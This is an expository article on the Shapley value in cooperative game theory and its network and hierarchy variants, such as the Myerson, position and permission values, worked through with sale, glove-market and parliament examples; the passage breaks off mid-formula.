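# The Shapley value for players in a network or hierarchy

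## What does the Shapley value pay when nothing restricts the players?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of people, firms or other players earns by working together. Each player receives the average amount they add when the players join one by one in random order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953), and economists and political scientists have since used it to split profits and costs and to measure the power of political parties in a parliament. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which takes as given what each group of players can achieve and studies what each player will, or should, receive (Serrano, *Cooperative Games*, 2007).

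Shapley's theory lets any set of players cooperate. In real groups, cooperation is often restricted: two people may have no way of talking to each other, an employee may need a manager's permission, or one company may control another through a third. Since the 1970s, game theorists have drawn such restrictions as graphs (points joined by lines or arrows) and worked out how they change the division of what the players earn together. The resulting rules modify the Shapley value and generally give the same result as the original when the graph restricts nobody.

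### Games and orders of joining

A game consists of a finite set $N$ of players and a number $v(S)$, the worth, for every coalition $S$. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the coalition of all the players is the grand coalition. The empty coalition has worth 0. Members can divide their coalition's worth among themselves in any way they like, which presupposes something like money. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, takes $v(S)$ to be what $S$ can secure whatever the outsiders do, and cautions that this number is too pessimistic if the outsiders could hurt $S$ only by seriously harming themselves.

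Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, use a sale as their example. Player 1 owns an object that she values at 10 dollars. Player 2 would get 20 dollars' worth of use from it and player 3 would get 30. A coalition that contains the seller is worth whatever the object is worth to the member who values it most, so

$$v(1)=10,\quad v(12)=20,\quad v(13)=30,\quad v(123)=30,$$

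and every coalition without the seller is worth 0.

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the worth rises when the player joins. It depends on who is already there. Player 3 adds 20 to the seller alone, 10 to the seller and player 2 together, and nothing to player 2 alone. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Three players have six orders:

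| Order of joining | Seller (1) adds | Buyer at 20 (2) adds | Buyer at 30 (3) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 21⅔ | 1⅔ | 6⅔ |

In practice this could mean that player 3 takes the object and pays 23⅓, of which the seller keeps 21⅔ and player 2 gets 1⅔, even though player 2 never owns the object. His presence also changes what the others get. Without him, the same calculation would give 20 to the seller and 10 to player 3.

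With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders, but many of them give a player the same marginal contribution. Collecting these gives Shapley's formula for the payoff of player $i$:

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that the players arriving before $i$ are exactly the other members of $S$. Those $|S|-1$ players can come in any order, and so can the $n-|S|$ players who arrive after $i$.

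Sometimes the Shapley value can be found without going through every order of arrival. In an example from Shapley's 1967 paper, a landlord owns a cornfield, $n-1$ peasants own nothing, and the crop is $f(l)$ when $l$ peasants work. The landlord is equally likely to arrive in each position. If she arrives $k$th, $k-1$ peasants are already there, so she adds $f(k-1)$. Her payoff is therefore the average of $f(0), f(1),\dots,f(n-1)$, and the peasants share the rest of the crop equally. For example, if there are two peasants and the crop is 0 when neither works, 3 when one works and 4 when both work, the landlord gets $(0+3+4)/3 = 7/3$ and each peasant gets $5/6$.

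### Dividends

The average over orders is easy to state, but it hides where a payoff comes from. For that it helps to break the worth of each coalition into pieces. The dividend of a coalition, written $\Delta_v(S)$, is the part of its worth that its smaller subcoalitions do not already account for:

$$\Delta_v(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta_v(T).$$

One starts with single players, whose dividends equal their worths, and works up to larger coalitions. In the sale, the seller alone has a dividend of 10. The seller and player 2 have a dividend of $20-10=10$, and the seller and player 3 have $30-10=20$. These three dividends add up to 40, but the grand coalition is worth only 30, so its dividend is −10. It is negative because players 2 and 3 compete for a single object. All other dividends are 0.

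A unanimity game is the simplest game with a single nonzero dividend. For a nonempty set of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other coalition. Any game is a sum of such games, each multiplied by a dividend:

$$v=\sum_{T}\Delta_v(T)\,u_T.$$

This holds because, for any coalition $S$, only the terms with $T\subseteq S$ contribute to the right-hand side, and these add up to $v(S)$ by the definition of the dividends.

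In a unanimity game nothing happens until the last member of $T$ arrives, and that player adds the whole 1. Each member of $T$ is equally likely to be last, so each gets $1/|T|$, and players outside $T$ get nothing. Marginal contributions add up across games, so the Shapley value of any game is

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(S)}{|S|}.$$

The members of each coalition split its dividend equally. John Harsanyi found this form in 1959, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) ranks it among the most important characterizations of the rule. In the sale, the seller gets $10+5+10-3⅓=21⅔$, player 2 gets $5-3⅓=1⅔$, and player 3 gets $10-3⅓=6⅔$, as before. The dividend form is also more convenient when a graph is added, because it often shows directly which dividends the graph moves from one coalition to another.

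### Why four axioms leave one rule

Equal splitting of dividends may look like one convention among many. Shapley's argument for it was that a few modest requirements rule out everything else. Textbooks usually give four axioms for a sharing rule, a function that assigns every player a payoff in every game:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to $v(N)$, the worth of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same payoff.
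- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's payoff in the sum is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two games.

The original paper had three axioms. The first, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value*, combines efficiency with the null player axiom.

At most one rule satisfies these axioms. In a unanimity game $u_T$ multiplied by any number $c$, positive or negative, players outside $T$ add nothing, so they get 0. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal payoffs. By efficiency these payoffs add up to $c$, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$. Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, so additivity fixes the payoffs in every game. Each player gets an equal share of the dividend of every coalition they belong to. The average over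 orders does satisfy all four axioms. Efficiency, for example, holds because the marginal contributions in each order add up to $v(N)$.

The result relies heavily on additivity, which is the hardest of the four conditions to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. It does have a natural interpretation for committees. If a system consists of two strictly independent parts, evaluating them separately should give the same distribution of power as evaluating the whole. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition he called marginality, which gives a player the same payoff in two games if the player's marginal contributions are the same in both. So someone who rejects additivity but thinks a player's payoff should depend only on what the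 player contributes still ends up with the Shapley value.

### Stability and convexity

None of the axioms requires the result to be one the players would accept. The standard test for this is whether the result lies in the core, the set of all divisions of $v(N)$ that give every coalition at least what it could earn alone.

In the sale, the seller and player 3 can earn the full 30 without player 2, so any division in the core gives player 2 nothing. The seller and player 2 can earn 20, so the seller must get at least 20. The core therefore consists of the divisions in which player 3 buys the object at a price between 20 and 30. The Shapley value is not in the core because it gives the seller and player 3 a total of 28⅓, and they could earn 30 by trading without player 2.

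Shapley's glove market shows how far the value can be from the core. Some players own one left glove each, others own one right glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the core gives the whole dollar to the owner of the left glove, while the Shapley value gives that player ⅔ and the other two ⅙ each. With seven left gloves and eight right gloves, the core still gives the right-glove owners nothing, while the Shapley value gives them about 34 cents each and the left-glove owners 61 cents each. Shapley points out that the eight right-glove owners could pick two of their number to withdraw from the market, which would make right gloves scarce and reduce sales by only one pair. The Shapley value reflects some of that bargaining power, unlike the core. This is a reasonable defence of the value as a measure of players' positions, but a coalition that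 can gain by leaving could still leave.

Monotonicity and superadditivity help to tell when the conflict arises. A game is monotone if adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth. It is superadditive if any two coalitions with no members in common can earn at least as much together as apart. The sale has both properties, but a game in which a boat carries two people and sinks with a third has neither.

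Convexity is more demanding. A game is convex if

$$v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)\ \ge\ v(S)+v(T)$$

for all coalitions $S$ and $T$, or equivalently if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. The sale fails this test, since player 3 adds 20 to the seller alone but only 10 once player 2 is there. The landlord's game is convex if, say, one peasant produces 1 and two produce 4.

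In a convex game the Shapley value always lies in the core. Suppose the players join in some order and each is paid their marginal contribution. Each member of a coalition $S$ joins a group that includes all the earlier members of $S$, and by convexity adds at least as much as if only those earlier members had been there. The members of $S$ therefore get at least $v(S)$ between them. This is true for every order, so it is also true for the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders. Convexity is not necessary, since the landlord's game with crops of 3 and 4 is not convex but its Shapley value is in the core.

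### Votes as games

A coalition's worth can represent winning rather than money. In *Simple Games*, Shapley (1954) studied games in which each coalition is worth 1 if it wins and 0 if it is powerless. For example, when three voters decide by majority, every pair wins. The core is empty because each pair would have to get at least 1, which requires a total of at least 1½, but all three voters together are worth only 1. The Shapley value still exists and gives each voter ⅓.

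If adding voters never turns a win into a loss, every order of joining contains exactly one player whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's Shapley value is then the share of orders in which that player is the decisive one. Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed this number as a measure of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), and political scientists call it the Shapley–Shubik index. Serrano computes it for several parliaments of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law:

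| Seats | Index of the larger parties | Index of each one- or two-seat party, or of each 13-seat party |
|---|---|---|
| 90, and five parties with 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 35, and five parties with 13 | ⅓ | 2/15 |
| 48, 48, and four parties with 1 | 3/10 each | 1/10 |
| 46, 46, 5, and three parties with 1 | ⅓ each | 0 |

In the second parliament, the party with 35 seats needs two partners to win, while four of the others can win without it. It is decisive exactly when it arrives third or fourth, which happens in a third of the orders. In the last two parliaments, power is only loosely related to seats. A party with a single seat has a tenth of the power in one and none in the other, and a party with 5 seats has as much power as a party with 46.

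### Graphs

An undirected graph consists of the players and a set of links, each joining two players. It suits two-way relations, such as being able to communicate. A path is a chain of links that visits no player twice, and a graph is connected if a path joins every two players. A cycle is a chain of at least three links that returns to its starting player without repeating any other player. A tree is a connected graph without cycles.

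A directed graph has arrows instead of links and can represent relations of authority. If an arrow runs from $i$ to $j$, then $i$ is a direct superior of $j$. The subordinates of $i$ are all the players one can reach from $i$ by following one or more arrows, and $i$ is a superior of each of them. Gilles and colleagues use an organization of six players with arrows from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, from 2 to 4, from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 6. Player 6 has one direct superior, player 4, but three superiors in total, players 1, 2 and 4. The graph has no directed cycle, meaning that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. It is not a directed tree, because player 4 has two direct superiors. Without the arrow from 1 to 4, it would be a directed tree, with one player at the top and exactly one direct superior for everyone else.

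There are two main ways to bring such a graph into the Shapley value. The first removes some or all of the worth of coalitions that the graph obstructs, then takes the ordinary Shapley value of this restricted game over all orders of joining. The Myerson value for communication networks and the permission values for hierarchies work this way. The second leaves every worth unchanged and limits which orders count, for instance to those in which superiors join before their subordinates.

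The choice can matter a lot. Suppose that in the sale the seller is the direct superior of both buyers. If the buyers need her permission to act, nothing changes, because coalitions without her were already worth 0. She still gets 21⅔. If she has to join first, only the top two rows of the table of orders remain. She then gets 10, player 2 gets 5 and player 3 gets 15.

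## How does a communication network change each player's share?

In the sale described above, all three players could deal with each other. Now suppose the seller and player 3 have never met, but player 2 knows both. The graph is then a line, 1-2-3, and the seller and player 3 can trade only if player 2 passes on their offers.

The economist Roger Myerson introduced the standard model of such situations in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). A coalition earns its full worth if links among its own members connect them all. Otherwise it falls apart into components, the largest connected groups inside it, and earns the sum of their worths. If $L$ is the set of links and $S/L$ the set of components of $S$, the restricted game is

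$$v^L(S)=\sum_{C\in S/L}v(C).$$

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

On the line, the only coalition whose worth changes is the seller with player 3, which falls from 30 to 10. That pair loses its dividend of 20. The dividend of the grand coalition rises from −10 to 10, because the best sale now takes all three players. The Myerson value for several possible graphs is as follows:

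| Links | Seller (1) | Buyer at 20 (2) | Buyer at 30 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 2-3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-2 and 2-3 | 18⅓ | 8⅓ | 3⅓ |
| All three | 21⅔ | 1⅔ | 6⅔ |

Player 2 gets five times as much when the players are connected in a line as when everyone can talk to everyone, because the better buyer depends on him in the line.

A communication graph can give a null player a positive share, or reduce a productive player's share to zero. *Myerson Interaction Index* (González-Ortega, Molina and Tejada, 2026) gives examples of both. In one, players 2 and 3 earn 1 together and player 1 adds nothing, but players 2 and 3 are connected only through player 1, so each of the three gets ⅓. In another, player 4 and any one or more of the other three players earn a total of 2. Without a graph, player 4 would get 1½ and the others ⅙ each. On the line 1-2-3-4, player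 4 is linked only to player 3, so these two get 1 each and players 1 and 2 get nothing.

### Why two axioms are enough

Myerson singled out this rule with only two axioms, neither of which mentions marginal contributions or orders of joining.

- Component efficiency: the members of each component of the whole graph share exactly what that component is worth.
- Fairness: deleting a link changes the payoffs of the two players at its ends by the same amount.

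In symbols, a sharing rule $f$ is fair if for every link $ij$

$$f_i(v,L)-f_i(v,L\setminus\{ij\})=f_j(v,L)-f_j(v,L\setminus\{ij\}).$$

In the sale, deleting the link between the seller and player 3 from the full graph lowers each one's share by 3⅓. Player 2's share rises by 6⅔, which the axiom does not restrict.

The sale also shows how the two axioms determine the payoffs. With no links, component efficiency gives 10, 0 and 0. The link 1-2 creates a further 10, which players 1 and 2 split equally, so the payoffs become 15, 5 and 0. The link 2-3 alone creates nothing, so the payoffs stay at 10, 0 and 0. If both links are present and the payoffs are $x_1,x_2,x_3$, fairness requires $x_1-10=x_2$ for the link 1-2 and $x_2-5=x_3$ for the link 2-3. Since the three payoffs must add up to 30, $x_2$ is 8⅓.

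The general proof is an induction on the number of links. Suppose that two rules $f$ and $g$ both satisfy the axioms. If there are no links, every player is a component and gets $v(i)$ under both. Now take a graph $L$ with at least one link, and suppose the rules agree on all graphs with fewer links. For any link $ij$ in $L$, fairness gives

$$f_i(L)-f_j(L)=f_i(L\setminus\{ij\})-f_j(L\setminus\{ij\})=g_i(L\setminus\{ij\})-g_j(L\setminus\{ij\})=g_i(L)-g_j(L).$$

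So $f_i(L)-g_i(L)$ is the same for the two players joined by any link, and therefore the same for everyone in a component. Both rules give that component the same total, so the difference must be 0.

The Myerson value satisfies the axioms. Deleting the link $ij$ can change the worth only of coalitions that contain both $i$ and $j$. In the game made up of these changes, $i$ and $j$ are therefore interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives them the same amount. By additivity, each of them loses that amount when the link is deleted. Component efficiency holds because players in different components add nothing to each other's coalitions.

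The name "fairness" is debatable for this condition. In *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), Myerson bases it on the common idea that two people who cooperate should gain equally, and admits that this requires comparing one person's gain with another's. If payoffs are money, the comparison is at least well defined. For other cases, he proves a version in which the gains are equal only after each player's gain is multiplied by a fixed weight.

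The Myerson value can also be derived by modifying Shapley's axioms. In *An Axiomatization of the Myerson Value*, Selçuk and Suzuki keep additivity and component efficiency, and require a payoff of 0 only for players who add nothing whenever they complete a connected coalition. They replace symmetry with the requirement that if the worth of a single coalition changes, the payoffs of all its members change equally. Only the Myerson value satisfies all four axioms.

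### Threatening to leave altogether

Fairness compares what two players lose if they stop talking to each other. A player in a negotiation might make a larger threat, namely to stop talking to everyone. The 1980 paper deals with this through a condition called balanced contributions. Write $L_{-j}$ for the graph after player $j$ has cut all their links. Then for any two players,

$$f_i(v,L)-f_i(v,L_{-j})=f_j(v,L)-f_j(v,L_{-i}).$$

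In other words, $i$ loses as much from $j$'s withdrawal as $j$ loses from $i$'s, even if the two players don't share a link. On the line 1-2-3 in the sale, the seller's share drops from 18⅓ to 15 if player 3 withdraws, and player 3's share drops from 3⅓ to 0 if the seller withdraws.

Balanced contributions implies fairness. It requires $f_i(L)-f_j(L)$ to equal $f_i(L_{-j})-f_j(L_{-i})$, and deleting the link $ij$ does not change the second difference, because neither $L_{-j}$ nor $L_{-i}$ contains that link. Balanced contributions and component efficiency together therefore also uniquely determine the Myerson value.

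The same paper extends the model to conferences of any size, such as committees, rather than only pairs, and to payoffs that need not be transferable between players. A unique fair rule still exists.

### Two routes and a bottleneck

Suppose five players are joined by the links 1-2, 1-3, 2-4, 3-4 and 4-5. Players 1 and 5 can earn 1 together if they can reach each other, and the other players contribute nothing else. Two paths connect them, one through players 2 and 4 and the other through players 3 and 4.

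Selçuk and Suzuki give a general formula for such cases. One lists the smallest connected coalitions that contain the productive players, adds up their unanimity games, subtracts the unanimity games of the unions of two of these coalitions, adds those of the unions of three, and so on. Here there are two such coalitions, so

$$v^L=u_{\{1,2,4,5\}}+u_{\{1,3,4,5\}}-u_{\{1,2,3,4,5\}}.$$

The last term corrects for double-counting coalitions that contain both routes. Players 1, 4 and 5 belong to all three coalitions, so each gets $\tfrac14+\tfrac14-\tfrac15=\tfrac{3}{10}$. Players 2 and 3 each belong to one of the smaller coalitions and the large one, so each gets $\tfrac14-\tfrac15=\tfrac1{20}$.

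Player 4 produces nothing but earns as much as players 1 and 5, because both routes run through her and the group loses as much without her as without either of them. Player 2, by contrast, is decisive only if players 1, 4 and 5 have all arrived and player 3 has not. This requires player 2 to arrive fourth and player 3 last, which happens in one order out of twenty. Without player 3, player 2 would be as indispensable as the others and would get ¼. Competition between players 2 and 3 reduces the intermediaries' total share on this stretch from ¼ to $\tfrac1{10}$, and players 1, 4 and 5 share the difference.

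On a tree, only one path connects any two players, so the calculation is simple. Each coalition's dividend in the original game is split equally among its members and all the players on the paths between them.

### Giving the payoff to links first

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are linked in the line 1-2-3, and players 1 and 3 must be connected to earn 1. The Myerson value gives each of the three players ⅓. The lecture notes *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* object that this does not reflect player 2's central position. Both links are necessary, so one could assign ½ to each link and split it equally between the two players it joins. The payoffs would then be ¼, ½ and ¼.

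This is the position value, which R. Meessen defined in a 1988 thesis and which Borm, Owen and Tijs (1992), in *On the position value for communication situations*, made widely known. It treats the links as the players of a new game. A set of links $A$ is worth what the grand coalition gains when only those links are available:

$$r(A)=v^A(N)-\sum_{j\in N}v(j).$$

Each player first receives what they can earn alone, and then half the Shapley value of each of their links in this new game.

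The position value is not fair in Myerson's sense. If players 1 and 2 on the line cut their link, player 1 loses ¼ and player 2 loses ½. It satisfies a different condition instead, as Marco Slikker proved in *A characterization of the position value* (2005). The condition, balanced link contributions, adds up the effects of breaking a player's links one at a time, rather than looking at the effect of breaking them all at once. If $L_i$ is the set of player $i$'s links, then for any two players

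$$\sum_{l\in L_j}\bigl[f_i(v,L)-f_i(v,L\setminus\{l\})\bigr]=\sum_{l\in L_i}\bigl[f_j(v,L)-f_j(v,L\setminus\{l\})\bigr].$$

On the line, player 2 can break two links, and player 1 loses a quarter for each, a total of a half. Player 1 can break only one link, and player 2 then loses a half, so the totals match as required. The position value is the only value that satisfies both this condition and component efficiency.

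If the graph has no cycles, the Myerson value and the position value differ in only one axiom. Both satisfy component efficiency and additivity, and under both, deleting a link that never affects what the grand coalition can earn leaves every player's payoff unchanged. They differ when a fixed amount is available only if every player who has a link takes part. The Myerson value then pays these players equally, while the position value pays them in proportion to their number of links, as van den Brink (2009) explains in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*. Van den Brink gives similar axioms for the average tree solution, whose payoffs on cycle-free graphs lie in the core of the restricted game if the original game is superadditive.

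Paying by links makes sense if each link takes work to maintain, since player 2 then does twice as much of it as either neighbour. It is harder to justify as a measure of bargaining power, because all three players on the line can block the project. The results are stranger in the five-player graph, where the link 4-5 gets $\tfrac7{15}$ and each of the other four links gets $\tfrac2{15}$. Player 1 therefore gets only $\tfrac2{15}$, the same as the replaceable players 2 and 3, while player 5 gets $\tfrac7{30}$. Players 1 and 5 are equally necessary, but each of player 1's links is easier to do without than player 5's only link.

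The position value also differs from the Shapley value on a complete graph, where every pair of players has a link. The Myerson value always agrees with the Shapley value on such a graph. In the sale with all three links, the position value gives 19⅙ to the seller, 4⅙ to player 2 and 6⅔ to player 3. Player 2 gets more than his Shapley value of 1⅔ because his link to player 3 offers another route to the best sale.

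*A mean value for games with communication structures* (Hamiache, 2003) proposes another rule that rewards central players, the mean value. Hamiache regards a good position in a network as an economic resource. If a project needs all $n$ players, one removes a player whose departure leaves the others connected and calculates the mean value for the remaining $n-1$ players. The mean value of the original project is the average over all such removals. On the line 1-2-3, removing either end leaves two players with ½ each, so the average is again ¼, ½ and ¼. On a line of four, the mean value gives ⅛ to each end and ⅜ to each player in the middle, while the position value gives ⅙ and ⅓, and the Myerson value gives everyone ¼.

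### Does it matter how players are connected?

The Myerson value depends only on which coalitions are connected. Kajii, Kojima and Ui (2006), in *A Refinement of the Myerson Value*, object that it therefore treats direct and indirect contact alike. Suppose players 1 and 2 meet, and players 2 and 3 meet. If all three also start meeting together, the Myerson value does not change, although players 1 and 3 can now speak directly.

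An alternative, the direct-connection Myerson value, treats a coalition as able to act only if every two members can attend a common meeting within it. Two axioms replace component efficiency. Under the first, a component has to share out its full worth only if all its members are in direct contact. Under the second, a player's payoff does not change when someone they never meet withdraws. The fairness axiom is unchanged, and this value is the only rule that satisfies all three.

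In the sale, if player 2 meets the other two players separately, this rule gives 15 to the seller, 5 to player 2 and nothing to player 3. A joint meeting of all three raises each payoff by 3⅓, to 18⅓, 8⅓ and 3⅓. The Myerson value assigns these higher payoffs with or without the joint meeting.

The stricter rule fits agreements that need everyone in the same room, but it seems too strict for this sale. Player 2 could easily carry an offer from player 3 to the seller, yet the rule shares out only 20 of the 30 dollars they could then earn.

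### Should a messenger earn as much as a partner?

Alarcón, Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada (2024), in *A new family of solutions for graph-restricted cooperative games*, make the opposite objection to Hamiache's. When players 1 and 3 must be joined on the line 1-2-3, player 2 only passes messages, yet the Myerson value gives him as much as each of the two who do the work. They consider this out of place in almost any realistic setting. The position value and the mean value give him even more.

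One solution lets each player do nothing, only pass on messages, or both pass on messages and take part. Taking part has a weight of 1, and only passing on messages has a weight $r$ between 0 and 1. The solution then applies an existing extension of the Shapley value for games with several levels of effort. On a tree, this splits each dividend in proportion to the weights. With $r=\tfrac1{10}$, the weights on the line are 1, $\tfrac1{10}$ and 1, so the payoffs are $\tfrac{10}{21}$, $\tfrac1{21}$ and $\tfrac{10}{21}$.

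If $r=1$, the rule is the Myerson value. If $r=0$, it is the Shapley value within each component, and players get nothing for carrying messages. For $r$ in between, the rule is not a fixed mixture of the two, because the weight on the Myerson value would have to vary with the network. Player 2's share of $\tfrac1{21}$ on the line of three would require a weight of $\tfrac17$. If the partners are the two ends of a line of four, each intermediary gets $\tfrac1{22}$, which would require a weight of $\tfrac2{11}$.

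The three rules give very different payoffs in the five-player graph:

| Player | Myerson value | Position value | Lower pay for messages, $r=\tfrac1{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.474 |
| 2 and 3, each | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.474 |

Whether player 4 should accept 0.047 depends on what the payoff is for. If it rewards effort, a small share for forwarding messages seems reasonable. If it predicts the result of bargaining, it is hard to see why she would accept a tenth of what player 1 gets, since she can stop the project just as easily. The rule also does not satisfy fairness in general. Two null players lose equally when the link between them is removed, but on the line of three, player 1 loses ten times as much as player 2 when their link is removed. Applying the rule also requires choosing a value for $r$.

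### Links of different strength

In the Myerson model, a link either exists or does not. *Values of games with weighted graphs* (González–Arangüena, Manuel and del Pozo, 2015) allows partial links by letting a coalition keep only a fraction of each dividend. The fraction depends on what the numbers on the links represent. If they are capacities, a route's capacity is that of its weakest link, and the coalition uses the route with the highest capacity. If they are distances, the fraction is 1/(1 + the length of the shortest route). If they are probabilities that independent links work, the fraction is the probability that the players are connected.

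In one example, two shy people, players 1 and 3, would like to start a relationship. They have little confidence in each other, so their direct link has a strength of only 0.1. Both are closer to player 2, with links of 0.4 and 0.5. The pair alone is therefore worth 0.1, but with player 2 as a go-between it is worth 0.4. The Shapley value of this weighted game gives 0.15 each to players 1 and 3 and 0.1 to player 2. In an ordinary graph with the same three links, player 2 would get nothing, because players 1 and 3 would not need him. Player 2 would also get nothing in the weighted game if the direct link had a strength of at least 0.4.

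If the same numbers are probabilities, either route might work, so the result depends on both routes and not just the best one. With player 2 present, the chance that players 1 and 3 are connected is $0.1+0.2-0.02=0.28$. Players 1 and 3 then get 0.11 each and player 2 gets 0.06. In both versions the payoffs add up to less than 1, the worth of a perfect connection, so component efficiency has to refer to the reduced worth.

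### Who needs whom

A payoff does not show whether two players are partners or rivals. An interaction index measures this for any group of players, and is positive if they complement each other and negative if they compete. The usual version based on the Shapley value assigns a coalition $S$ the number

$$I_v(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

For a single player, this is the Shapley value. González-Ortega and colleagues apply the same formula to the restricted game and call the result the Myerson interaction index. They show that it is the only index that satisfies a set of axioms including component efficiency and a version of fairness for groups.

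In the sale, the two buyers have an index of −5 when everyone can talk, because they want the same object. On the line 1-2-3, their index rises to +5 because player 3 needs player 2 to reach the seller. The index for the seller and player 3 falls from 15 to 5. González-Ortega and colleagues suggest that the index could also help explain the predictions of machine-learning models whose input features form a graph, such as a graph of causal relationships.

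### Computing the Myerson value

The definition asks for an average over all orders of joining, but one only needs the worths of connected coalitions. Suppose a connected coalition $S$ has $k$ members and $b$ neighbours, meaning outsiders with a link to at least one member. As players join in random order, $v(S)$ enters the total when the last member of $S$ arrives, provided no neighbour has come yet. It leaves the total again when the first neighbour arrives and $S$ becomes part of something larger. Counting the orders in which each player causes one of these events gives

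$$\mu_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(k-1)!\,b!}{(k+b)!}\,v(S)\;-\sum_{S:\ i\text{ is a neighbour}}\frac{k!\,(b-1)!}{(k+b)!}\,v(S),$$

where both sums run over connected coalitions only. For example, player 3 on the line in the sale gets a third of 30 from the grand coalition and loses a third of 20 from the coalition of the other two, which leaves 3⅓.

A simple search can list the connected coalitions without visiting any others. It starts with one player, picks a neighbour of the current group, and follows two branches, one where the neighbour joins and one where it is permanently excluded. A branch ends when the group has no undecided neighbours left. After finding every connected coalition containing the first player, the search removes that player and starts again with another. It finds each connected coalition exactly once, and the work per coalition grows only moderately with the size of the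 graph.

The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the shape of the network. With 30 players on a line, there are only 465 connected coalitions, because each one is an unbroken stretch. If 29 of the players are each linked only to the remaining one, there are more than 500 million. On a complete graph every coalition is connected, so there are over a billion. No exact method can avoid this growth for arbitrary games, because the worth of every connected coalition affects somebody's payoff.

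Shares can be much easier to compute in games with more structure. If only a few coalitions have nonzero dividends and the graph is a tree, one can find the paths between the members of each such coalition and split its dividend among the players on those paths. This works no matter how many connected coalitions the tree contains. For a large network without such structure, one can estimate the shares by sampling random orders in which the players join and averaging their marginal contributions.

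## How is the payoff shared when players need permission from superiors?

Authority runs in one direction, unlike a communication link. Gilles and colleagues introduce it by changing the sale example. The seller now has only the right to use the object, while player 2, the buyer who values it at 20 dollars, owns it. She needs his permission to sell the object or even keep using it, but he cannot simply take it back, because the right to use it is hers.

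In the graph, an arrow runs from player 2 to the seller. The seller alone is now worth 0 instead of 10, and the seller with player 3 is worth 0 instead of 30. The seller and player 2 can still earn 20 together, and all three can earn 30. The Shapley value of this new game differs both from the unrestricted payoffs and from those on the line 1-2-3, where player 2 only passed on offers:

| Role of player 2 | Seller (1) | Buyer at 20 (2) | Buyer at 30 (3) |
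|---|---|---|---|
| Only a buyer | 21⅔ | 1⅔ | 6⅔ |
| Buyer and go-between | 18⅓ | 8⅓ | 3⅓ |
| Buyer and owner | 13⅓ | 13⅓ | 3⅓ |

Ownership gives player 2 a further 11⅔ dollars, 8⅓ from the seller and 3⅓ from player 3. The seller and player 2 get equal payoffs because no coalition can earn anything without both of them. A go-between controls only the seller's access to the better buyer, so the seller can still keep and use the object, which is worth 10 dollars to her. An owner can also veto this use, and so gets 5 dollars more than a go-between.

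### When every superior must agree

The example follows the conjunctive rule, under which a player needs permission from all direct superiors. Those superiors need permission from theirs, so a coalition can act on its own only if it contains all its members' superiors, direct and indirect. Gilles and colleagues call such a coalition autonomous.

A coalition that is not autonomous may still contain some players who can act. The union of two autonomous coalitions is autonomous, so every coalition $S$ has a single largest autonomous part, which may be empty. It consists of the players in $S$ whose superiors are all in $S$. In the six-player organization described earlier, the arrows run from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, from 2 to 4, from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 6. In the coalition of players 1, 4 and 6, only player 1 can act, because player 2 is a superior of both 4 and 6 and is not in the coalition.

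If $\sigma(S)$ is the largest autonomous part of $S$, the restricted game is

$$r^c(S)=v(\sigma(S)).$$

The conjunctive permission value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

A communication network splits a coalition into components that each keep their own worth, whereas a hierarchy leaves only one part able to act. The other members contribute nothing, not even what they could have produced alone. *Networks, Communication and Hierarchy* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2021) explains that two coalitions that can act in a hierarchy can always act together, while two connected coalitions in a communication network are sure to be connected when combined only if they share a member. The two structures also differ in who can leave. On the line 1-2-3, either end player can leave and the other two remain connected, but in a chain of command from 1 to 2 to 3, only player 3 can leave without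 disabling anyone else.

### Superiors share in each dividend

The conjunctive rule moves the dividend of each coalition $T$ to $\alpha(T)$, the set $T$ together with all superiors of its members. Gilles and colleagues prove that the restriction turns the unanimity game on $T$ into the unanimity game on $\alpha(T)$.

Suppose a coalition $S$ contains all of $\alpha(T)$. Since $\alpha(T)$ is autonomous, it belongs to the part of $S$ that can act, so $T$ can do its work. If $S$ lacks someone in $\alpha(T)$, then a member of $T$ or one of their superiors is missing, so $T$ cannot do its work. The worth is therefore 1 exactly when $S$ contains $\alpha(T)$.

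Every game is a sum of unanimity games multiplied by dividends, so the conjunctive permission value of player $i$ is

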